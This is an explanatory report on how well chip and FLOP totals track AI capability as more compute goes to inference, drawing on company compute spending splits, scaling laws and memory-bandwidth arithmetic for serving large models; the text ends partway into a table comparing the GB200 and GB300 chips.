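# How well aggregate compute counts measure AI capability when workloads shift to inference

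## What a compute count measures, and two meanings of capability

An aggregate compute count is a total of AI chips, or of the arithmetic those chips perform, for a model, a company, a country or the world. Governments use these totals to choose which AI models to oversee and to limit chip exports, and forecasters use them to estimate future progress. This practice began when better AI systems came mainly from larger training runs. Developers now use a growing share of their chips to run existing models, and the same total can represent very different amounts of useful work.

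### Training, inference and tokens

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a network that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The text enters and leaves the network as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. (In the corpus behind *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token.)

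In pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network and adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. Shorter phases follow, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software scores the attempts. Inference is the use of the model to generate an answer to a prompt, token by token. One request takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. But a popular model may answer hundreds of millions of people, and Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that total inference computation can then exceed training computation by several orders of magnitude.

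### Operations, peak speed and achieved speed

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its rate. Pistillo and colleagues compare the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, a chip's working speed to the car's speed on the road, and the chip's theoretical peak to the car's top speed.

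*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. A week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Real workloads fall short of this because the chip's arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Transformer Math*, a guide by EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, reports 150 to 180 trillion FLOP/s per A100 for the group's own training software. That is 48% to 58% of the peak, a share called the utilisation. *Estimation*, the guide to the methods behind the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%.

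A peak figure also means little without the number format, because chips run faster on numbers with fewer bits. The developers of MedBERT, a medical model, trained it for a week on one V100 chip but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. According to Epoch AI, this missing information alone could change the estimate of training compute by a factor of four.

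### Two rules of thumb

Most published estimates of training compute rest on a count of operations per parameter per token. In a standard language model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, or 2 FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* shows that, for each layer, the backward pass performs two more matrix multiplications of the same size as the original one. One computes the correction to the layer's parameters, and the other computes the signal that earlier layers need for their own corrections. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token to the original 2.

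Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some parts of the network, so training and inference compute are both calculated using only the "active" parameters, meaning those the token passes through.

For example, Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the training rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The inference rule gives 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token Chinchilla processes afterwards. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that inference has used as much computation as training once Chinchilla has processed 4.2 trillion tokens. For any dense model, one in which every parameter is active, the same division puts this point at three times the number of training tokens.

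Both rules leave out the computation for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. In training, it equals the rest of the computation only when the text is about eight times as long, in tokens, as the network is wide, which is about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. The omission matters little for short exchanges but more for systems that work through long documents or whole code bases.

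### Four quantities that share one name

People use "compute" to mean hardware, operations or speed. The table gives an example of each of four quantities that people mix up, using the Chinchilla training run and an imaginary data centre with 10,000 A100 chips.

| Quantity | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla |
| Stock of chips | Chips, or H100-equivalents | 10,000 A100s |
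| Peak speed of that stock | FLOP/s | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations the stock delivers in a year | FLOP | 3.9 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation |

The first quantity describes a finished model, so it is fixed once training ends. The chip stock and its peak speed describe equipment on a given date. To estimate a year's operations from them, an analyst has to assume a utilisation rate and that the chips run all year. On those assumptions, the imaginary data centre could repeat the Chinchilla run about 67 times in a year. It could also spend the year answering questions instead of training models.

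AI chip stocks include many different models, so analysts convert them to a common unit, most often the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit therefore measures peak speed and does not show how much of that speed is used or for what.

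### Why training compute became a proxy for capability

Training compute got its special standing from scaling laws, curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, while they varied the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation. When the other factors were well chosen, loss fell as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 11%, and doubling it lowered the loss by about 3%. These gains are small relative to their cost, but the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude, so a developer could predict a large run's result from a series of small ones.

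Training compute also has practical advantages as a legal trigger. A developer can calculate the FLOP before training starts from the planned number of parameters and tokens, but cannot test the model's abilities until the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data, and that a developer cannot easily reduce the figure without making the model worse. The EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order both adopted a compute trigger.

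Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Some abilities appear to jump while loss declines smoothly, and on a few tasks larger models did worse for a while. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats training compute as a proxy for capability and only a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Scaling curves also have different slopes under different experimental conditions, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) classes a scaling law as a local empirical model.

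Chinchilla itself shows how far apart two models with the same count can be. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to spend a fixed budget. They fitted the loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters constants. Since the budget fixes only the product of N and D, a developer can spend it on a large model and little text or on a smaller model and more text, and the loss will differ. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that most of any extra budget go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and they built Chinchilla as a test, with the training budget of an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher has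 four times as many parameters and saw about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tasks, and by more than 7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. It also needs only a quarter of the computation per token when people use it.

So training compute ranks models fairly well when they come from similar designs and methods. This evidence links capability to the FLOP used in a training run, not to a stock of chips. Anyone who reads a national or company chip total as a measure of capability must also assume something about what the chips are doing.

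### Capability level and volume of work

"Capability" is also ambiguous. It can mean capability level, which is how hard a task the best available system can complete, or volume of work, which is how many tasks of a given difficulty the available systems can complete in a month or a year. For example, whether an AI system can find a certain kind of software flaw depends on its capability level, while the number of programs it can check in a week is a measure of volume.

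Existing measures tend to capture either level or volume. Epoch AI combines the scores of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures level, so a model's score stays the same whether ten people use the model or ten million. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* addresses volume. It estimates how much use the world's 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could support if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model. Doubling the number of chips would roughly double the amount of work the model could do, but its level would stay the same.

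The two meanings are not fully independent. On some problems a system does better when it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, so a large enough supply of inference raises the level too. That effect varies a great deal from task to task, and a first comparison is simplest with computation per task held fixed.

### Two fleets with the same count

Suppose two companies each have 1 million H100-equivalents of identical chips and start the year with the same model. One, the trainer, puts 80% of its fleet into building a successor and 20% into serving customers. The other, the server, reverses that split.

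Today both companies can complete the same hardest task because they run the same model, but the serving company handles four times the volume. Comparing chip counts doesn't show this difference in capability, because the companies have the same number of chips.

After a year the trainer has a new model with four times the training compute of anything the server could have built with its 20%. The exponent from Kaplan and colleagues implies that this lowers the loss by about 7%. No formula converts that reduction into specific new abilities, but past experience suggests that the trainer's model should be better. It should also need more compute to run. If both companies follow the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, four times the training compute means twice the parameters and hence twice the FLOP per token. If the trainer now switches 80% of its fleet to customers, it will produce about half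 as many tokens as the server. The server will still do more of the work that both models can do, assuming that both need the same number of tokens for it, but it can't do the tasks that only the new model can complete.

The result depends on what the companies do in the meantime. The trainer's 80% will not all go into one model, because the run that produces the named model follows a long series of experiments, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains. The server earns revenue, which it can use to rent more chips. It can also train a smaller model on more text than the budget-optimal recipe prescribes. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes this as a way to make inference cheaper without losing quality. EleutherAI recommends this approach for almost all applications, with developers first choosing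 an acceptable running cost and then training the largest model that stays within it for as long as possible.

Actual companies fall between the two extremes, and their positions change over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its computing that year roughly evenly between inference and the combination of research and training, which had taken a larger share the year before. It also estimates that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. The deal moved that computing from one developer's models to another's without changing the world total.

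### From chips to finished tasks

For volume of work, the path from a chip total to a result can be written as a product:

tasks completed per year = chips sold × share running × share assigned to the work × tokens per chip per year × tasks completed per token

The second factor is already uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running at that date. If they take six months, about 12 million were. The five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the running total, and the rest went to uses as varied as smaller language models, biology and social media recommender systems. Each developer also divides its share among research, training and serving customers.

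A model's capability level depends on how much of the fleet a developer commits to one training run, for how long and at what utilisation. It also depends on how well the resulting FLOP turn into lower loss and useful abilities.

The number of tokens a serving chip produces depends on the size of the model and on memory and networking, which an H100-equivalent doesn't measure. Output per chip can change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models on long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The number of tokens needed per task also varies. One system may solve a problem in a thousand tokens where another needs a hundred thousand or fails altogether, and failed attempts also use chip time. A chip count tracks the volume of finished work only if all these other factors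 stay constant or someone has measured how they changed.

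## How computing is divided between training, experiments and inference

OpenAI spent about a quarter of its computing budget on inference in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, the share that went to serving paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The evidence for a shift towards inference is therefore strong at OpenAI, but suggests the opposite at Anthropic. Companies rarely publish how they use their chips, and most available figures are sums of money that analysts have pieced together from investor documents, press reports and share offerings.

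### OpenAI's budget in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 figures are based on reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. OpenAI spreads the cost of research compute over several years in its accounts, so the $1 billion is only part of that cost. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. It then combined training and research into $5 billion of research and development (R&D), because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. Under these assumptions, inference made up 26% of total compute spending. The share would be 23% with a three-year spread, or 31% if the $1 billion was the full cost of research compute.

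OpenAI showed the underlying documents to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year are projections. The inference figure presumably also excludes the computing Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI checked the $1.8 billion against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and found that it implies a plausible margin of about 50%.

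Epoch AI separately estimated what OpenAI spent on final training runs, the ones that produced released models. It counted models released between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the cluster size (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the run length (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The low ends of those ranges multiply to about $130 million and the high ends to about $1.2 billion, so the estimate is rough. For the other models, it estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars.

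These runs cost about $500 million in total, roughly 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute and 7% of its total compute spending that year. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments, synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training) and other research.

By 2025 the balance had shifted toward inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year, with about half of it for R&D. R&D spending therefore rose by about 60%, from $5 billion to about $8 billion, while inference spending more than quadrupled. Epoch AI had earlier cited a projection of about $9 billion for R&D, which would put the inference share a little under half. The share would be higher if it included the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. On Epoch AI's high estimate, that computing equals 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, and including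 it would raise the inference share from 50% to 60%.

### Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai

The table compares OpenAI's figures with those of three other developers. Two of these, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents contain unusually detailed accounts.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
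| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion, including free use | at most 34% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

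Epoch AI based Anthropic's 2025 row on a December 2025 report in The Information, which gave $4.1 billion for training models, revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. That margin means the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, paid for delivering the service, and Epoch AI treated all of this as inference. Anthropic's share prospectus later gave a total for compute of $7.3 billion instead of $6.8 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Depending on how much of the extra $0.5 billion went to inference, the inference share for 2025 could be anywhere from 37% to 44%.

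The prospectus also gives the most recent split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and the outlet estimates that free use of Claude, Anthropic's model, cost at most another $640 million. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Paying and free users together therefore accounted for at most 34% of the spending, compared with at most 49% a year earlier.

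The inference share fell because R&D compute grew about fivefold that year, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. Revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic also said in the prospectus that customers wanted more computing than it had, so the amount it served depended on supply and on its own priorities. The inference share was therefore a poor measure of demand, which was growing rapidly even as the share fell.

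Spending has risen quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than for the whole first half. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic met extra demand by buying $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A dollar therefore bought fewer chip-hours on the short-term contracts, so the split of spending between training, experiments and inference can change without any change in how the company uses its chips.

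The low inference shares at MiniMax and Z.ai partly reflect how few customers they had. Z.ai took in $27 million of revenue in the half-year and spent $183 million on R&D compute. Z.ai also releases models that anyone can download, and when another company runs one on its own chips, that inference doesn't appear in Z.ai's accounts.

As at OpenAI, final training runs took a minority of R&D compute spending at both companies. Epoch AI estimates the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, using slightly different periods from those in the table. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide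 error ranges, so they don't support a more precise conclusion.

Final training runs may account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Chips in a final run stay busy, while chips used for experiments often wait between jobs or run jobs that fail, so a dollar spent on experiments usually produces fewer operations.

### The frontier developers' share of the world's chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

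| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at the time, and divided the power by the amount each type of server needs. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gave 1.64 million for 2025, almost the same as the first. The two methods differed more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000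 from spending.

Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor and may have had reasons to skew the number. The number is also hard to reconcile with reported cloud spending, since it would give Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending was only 42% as large. The gap may exist because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for the Amazon and Google chips that make up much of its fleet.

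The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs depend mostly on judgement, because their parent companies use the same chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI assumed a median of 46% for DeepMind's share of Google's working chips, with a range of 32% to 67%. For Meta's laboratory it assumed 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%, and called that range "pretty rough".

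The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's running chips if installation takes three months and 51% if it takes six, so the five developers' share was probably below half. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate for OpenAI alone, about 10% to 15%, is more certain.

A world total is therefore a poor measure of what the best models can do. Most of the chips it counts probably belong to users who don't build those models, and even a leading developer uses only a small part of its chips to train its frontier models. Suppose OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working chips, gave half of them to R&D, and used a tenth of that half for final training runs, as it did in 2024. Those runs would then have used 0.5% to 0.75% of the world's AI computing. This estimate mixes figures from two years and treats spending as chip time, but the order of magnitude is probably right.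 OpenAI could have made its final runs several times larger by moving chips from experiments, without changing the world total.

OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing grew about threefold. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share of the world's AI computing and keep growing a third faster than the world. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. During that time, a forecaster who used world growth as a proxy would underestimate the growth in the two companies' computing. After that, there would be few chips left to take over from other users, so the companies could grow only about as fast as chip production allows.

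The world's total computing power limits what any developer could use, and that limit is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Inference that improves the next model

All the splits so far depend on a boundary between inference and R&D that has become hard to draw. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the chips generate these the same way they generate answers for customers. The same is true when a model writes synthetic data, or when it works as an agent inside the company, writing code and running experiments for the researchers. In all three cases the chips perform inference but the purpose is R&D, so the computing could be counted as either.

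Company accounts mostly classify computing by its purpose. Epoch AI counts synthetic data generation as R&D, and Anthropic's own use of Claude falls outside the cost of serving customers. Growth in inference can therefore appear in the figures as growth in R&D. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, and customer prices are not the same as chip time, but the growth suggests that internal use may not stay negligible.

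AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI progress becomes very fast, projects that a leading company would use 20% of its compute to generate synthetic data, 5% to 10% to run AI systems that do research, and another 35% for the experiments those systems carry out. At least 25% of the company's compute would therefore go to inference for internal use.

To see how much the boundary matters, suppose a developer logs 100 million chip-hours in a month, all on identical chips. The share for customers is close to Anthropic's in early 2026, but the division of the rest is invented.

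| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the next model | 8 | Training |
| Experiments | 17 | Training |
| Parameter updates in reinforcement learning | 5 | Training |
| Rollouts | 18 | Inference |
| Synthetic data | 8 | Inference |
| Internal research agents | 10 | Inference |
| Free users | 7 | Inference |
| Paying customers | 27 | Inference |

The inference share calculated from the same log can correctly range from 27% to 70%, depending on what counts as inference. It is 27% if only use by paying customers counts, 34% if free users are added, and 44% if the internal agents are added as well. Counting every hour in which the chips generate tokens gives 70%.

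Inference's share also depends on whether computing is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. Epoch AI assumed in its cost calculations that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. It assumed lower ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference. If the training rows in the example run at 30% of peak and the inference rows at 10%, the training hours produce 9 units of FLOP and the inference hours 7. Inference then makes up 44% of the FLOP, although it took 70% of the chip-hours. Paying customers account for only 17% of the FLOP.

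Prices can also change paying customers' share. If 10 million of their hours ran on short-term rentals at twice the normal price, these customers would account for 34% of the spending but still 27% of the hours.

The right share depends on the question. The 34% for outside users suits an estimate of how much work the public gets from the company. A chip designer would use the 70%, since rollouts and customer requests put similar demands on the hardware. A forecaster estimating how much the company is investing in better models would start from the 66% that went to everything except outside users. Subtracting the 70% from the total would leave only 30%, a large underestimate of that investment.

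Published figures for the whole industry differ in much the same way, because they measure different things. One widely repeated forecast puts inference at about two thirds of AI compute in 2026, while 451 Research, a market research firm, puts it at 34% of infrastructure spending. These figures don't contradict each other, and the invented company could honestly publish something close to either. Infrastructure spending also covers more than computing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that some of the large cloud companies' capital spending goes to data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. And because more than half of the world's AI chips may be outside the leading laboratories, an industry-wide share is weak evidence of the split inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

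The measured split between training and inference also depends on the time of day. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand to reduce its costs, according to a source who spoke to Axios. The same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and train models at night. A snapshot taken at the busiest hour would show a high inference share, and an inspector who classified whole data centres as "training" or "inference" sites could mislabel those that do both.

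### Proposals to report compute by use

Better data would have to come from the companies, which already need such records to plan capacity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) proposes that companies report how their compute divides between different uses. If AI systems take over more of the research, internal agents should use more compute, a change that neither chip totals nor revenue would reveal.

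A single "inference" line would not be enough, because the developer in the invented example could move 10 million chip-hours from paying customers to internal agents and still report 70% inference. A report with one row for each use would let readers add up the rows to suit their question. It would also help to list chip-hours next to dollars, since short-term rentals distort the dollar figures, and to average over several months, since the split changes during the day.

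Computing that runs a developer's models on another company's cloud needs its own counting rule. When Amazon or Google offers Claude to customers, Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's versions of its products and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, and estimates that this choice could change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. Two companies could therefore fill in the same form honestly and report different inference shares for the same business, unless the form stated who should count those chips.

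Companies have reason to resist disclosing how they divide their compute, because the split would show competitors how much a developer is committing to its next model. Anthropic's prospectus had to disclose much else, but it describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how the company divides it. Reporting the split to a regulator in confidence would partly address the concern about competitors, but outside forecasters would still have to estimate it from dollar figures.

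## Why peak arithmetic speed does not give the number of tokens served

In a 2026 benchmark, each Nvidia GB200 chip processed 231 tokens per second with four requests in progress and 12,587 with about two thousand. Both figures come from *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, and are for the same model and request length. The chip's peak arithmetic rate was also the same. The difference came mainly from how much work the chips did each time they fetched data from memory.

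### Operations per byte

A chip keeps a model's parameters in memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units to use them. The arithmetic intensity of a computation is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. A chip's break-even intensity is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. Each second, a GB200 can perform 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations and move 8 trillion bytes, so it breaks even at about 310 operations per byte. Below that intensity, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time because data doesn't arrive fast enough.

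Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying a table of parameters by the numbers that represent the tokens. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, give the intensity of this step for a table of m × d parameters and L tokens:

operations per value moved = 2mdL / (md + dL + mL)

Processing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and the chip must also move the parameters, inputs and results to and from memory. Suppose the parameters form an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix and each value takes 2 bytes. With one token, a GB200 performs about 1 operation per byte moved and can reach only 0.3% of its peak speed. With 8,000 tokens, it performs about 2,700 operations per byte, because it fetches the parameters once and uses them for every token. It needs to process about 340 tokens together before memory bandwidth stops limiting its speed.

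Calculating and moving data can mostly happen at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time = max(operations ÷ peak FLOP/s, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

In what engineers call the roofline model, a chip's speed is limited by either its peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth. Training passes thousands of tokens through each layer at once, so arithmetic is usually the limit. Peak FLOP/s is therefore a reasonable guide to training speed, except during reinforcement learning rollouts.

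### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages with very different arithmetic intensities. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, much as in training. It stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

During decode, the model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step, the chip has to read the parameters again, along with the KV cache for all the text so far. Batching, which means handling many users together, lets a server read the parameters once per step for the whole group. But each user has a different text, so every extra user adds another KV cache to read.

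Mixture-of-experts models need even more users to keep the arithmetic units busy. Kimi K2.6, for example, has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. In a large batch, different tokens need different parts of the network, so the chips fetch nearly all the parameters at every step.

### A worked example with Kimi K2.6

In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how fast a rack of 72 GB200 chips could serve Kimi K2.6. The rack's peak arithmetic speed is 720 PFLOP/s (720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) for 4-bit numbers and half that for 8-bit numbers. Its memory bandwidth is 576 terabytes (TB) per second. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and B is the number of users the rack serves at once.

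Arithmetic is the limit in prefill. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, prefill takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per user, or 0.7 milliseconds (ms) at the 4-bit peak. Attention, which runs at 8 bits, brings the total to about 1 ms per user. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes (GB) at half a byte each, and the rack can read them once for all users in 0.9 ms. Writing the KV caches adds only 0.0005 ms per user.

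In decode, the rack reads the 500 GB a thousand times, once for each output token, which takes 868 ms. Reading the KV caches adds about 0.5 ms per user over the thousand steps. Epoch AI gives two figures for the arithmetic, 0.3 ms per user in its first derivation and 0.5 ms when it combines the two stages. With either figure, decode alone takes longer to move data than to calculate, however many users there are.

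The rack can use the idle arithmetic units during decode to process pieces of the next users' prompts, a method called chunked prefill. The time for a whole batch is then roughly the larger of two totals:

arithmetic time = 1.3B to 1.5B ms

memory time = 869 + 0.5B ms

The two are equal at 869 users if decode takes 0.5 ms of arithmetic per user, and at 1,086 users if it takes 0.3 ms. The table shows what happens below and above that number of users.

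| Users at once | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 130–150 ms | 109,000 |
| 500 | 1,119 ms | 650–750 ms | 447,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,369 ms | 1,300–1,500 ms | 667,000–730,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,869 ms | 2,600–3,000 ms | 667,000–769,000 |

With 100 users, the rack uses about 15% of its peak arithmetic rate, and faster arithmetic units wouldn't help. Past the crossover, arithmetic is the limit, and extra users only make everyone wait longer. Longer prompts lower the crossover because the arithmetic for attention grows faster than the prompt. With 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI puts the crossover at 130 users.

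### From one rack to all Blackwell chips

To allow for the gap between peak and achieved speeds, Epoch AI fitted its formula to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend sending data to each other, which the formula doesn't model separately.

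These corrections divide the arithmetic times above by 0.65 and the memory times by 0.3, which moves the crossover a long way, to somewhere between 4,500 and 8,700 users. So whether a rack is limited by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth depends heavily on the software it runs, even when the model and chips are known.

Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack produces 400,000 output tokens per second, after the corrections and an allowance for speculative decoding, a method that produces several tokens per step. It then scales this estimate up to the 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. (The GB300 is a later version of the same chip design, Blackwell.) Together these racks made up about 40% of the world's AI computing, measured in FLOP/s.

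| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The last column multiplies Epoch AI's estimates by the number of tokens in each request. Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, although the chips are the same. Most of the drop occurs because the model reads 16 times as much text for each token it writes. Total tokens processed fall less than threefold.

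The estimates also treat every request as new text. An AI agent working through a long task usually resends the same text with a few additions, so the server can reuse its KV cache and skip most of the prefill. The figure for 128,000 tokens may therefore be too low for agents. However, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes agents that start helper agents with no earlier text to reuse. Each helper's first prompt needs a full prefill, and many of these prompts can arrive at once.

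Measured results suggest that the figure for 8,000 tokens is optimistic. At 36 tokens per second for each user, just above the minimum of 35 that Epoch AI assumed, SemiAnalysis measured 12,576 tokens per second per GB200 chip, counting both input and output. Since one token in nine is output, a rack of 72 chips would write about 100,000 tokens per second, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. The benchmark didn't use speculative decoding, which Epoch AI estimates would raise output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but even with that increase, Epoch AI's estimate would be at least twice as high. Epoch AI notes that the largest runs behind its calibration used far fewer chips than a full rack. At the measured rate, all 48,000 racks would produce about 5 billion output tokens per second instead of 20 billion.

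The number format may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI assumes that the parameters are 4-bit integers (INT4) and that the chips process them at their full 4-bit speed. Nvidia designed the chips to reach that speed with its own 4-bit format, NVFP4. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, a B200, another Blackwell chip, peaked at about 3,900 tokens per second with NVFP4 and 1,800 with INT4, although both formats use 4 bits per parameter.

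### When more arithmetic yields more tokens

Comparing the GB300 with the GB200 helps show how much peak arithmetic speed matters, because the GB300 improves on the GB200 in only some respects.

| Per chip | GB200 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
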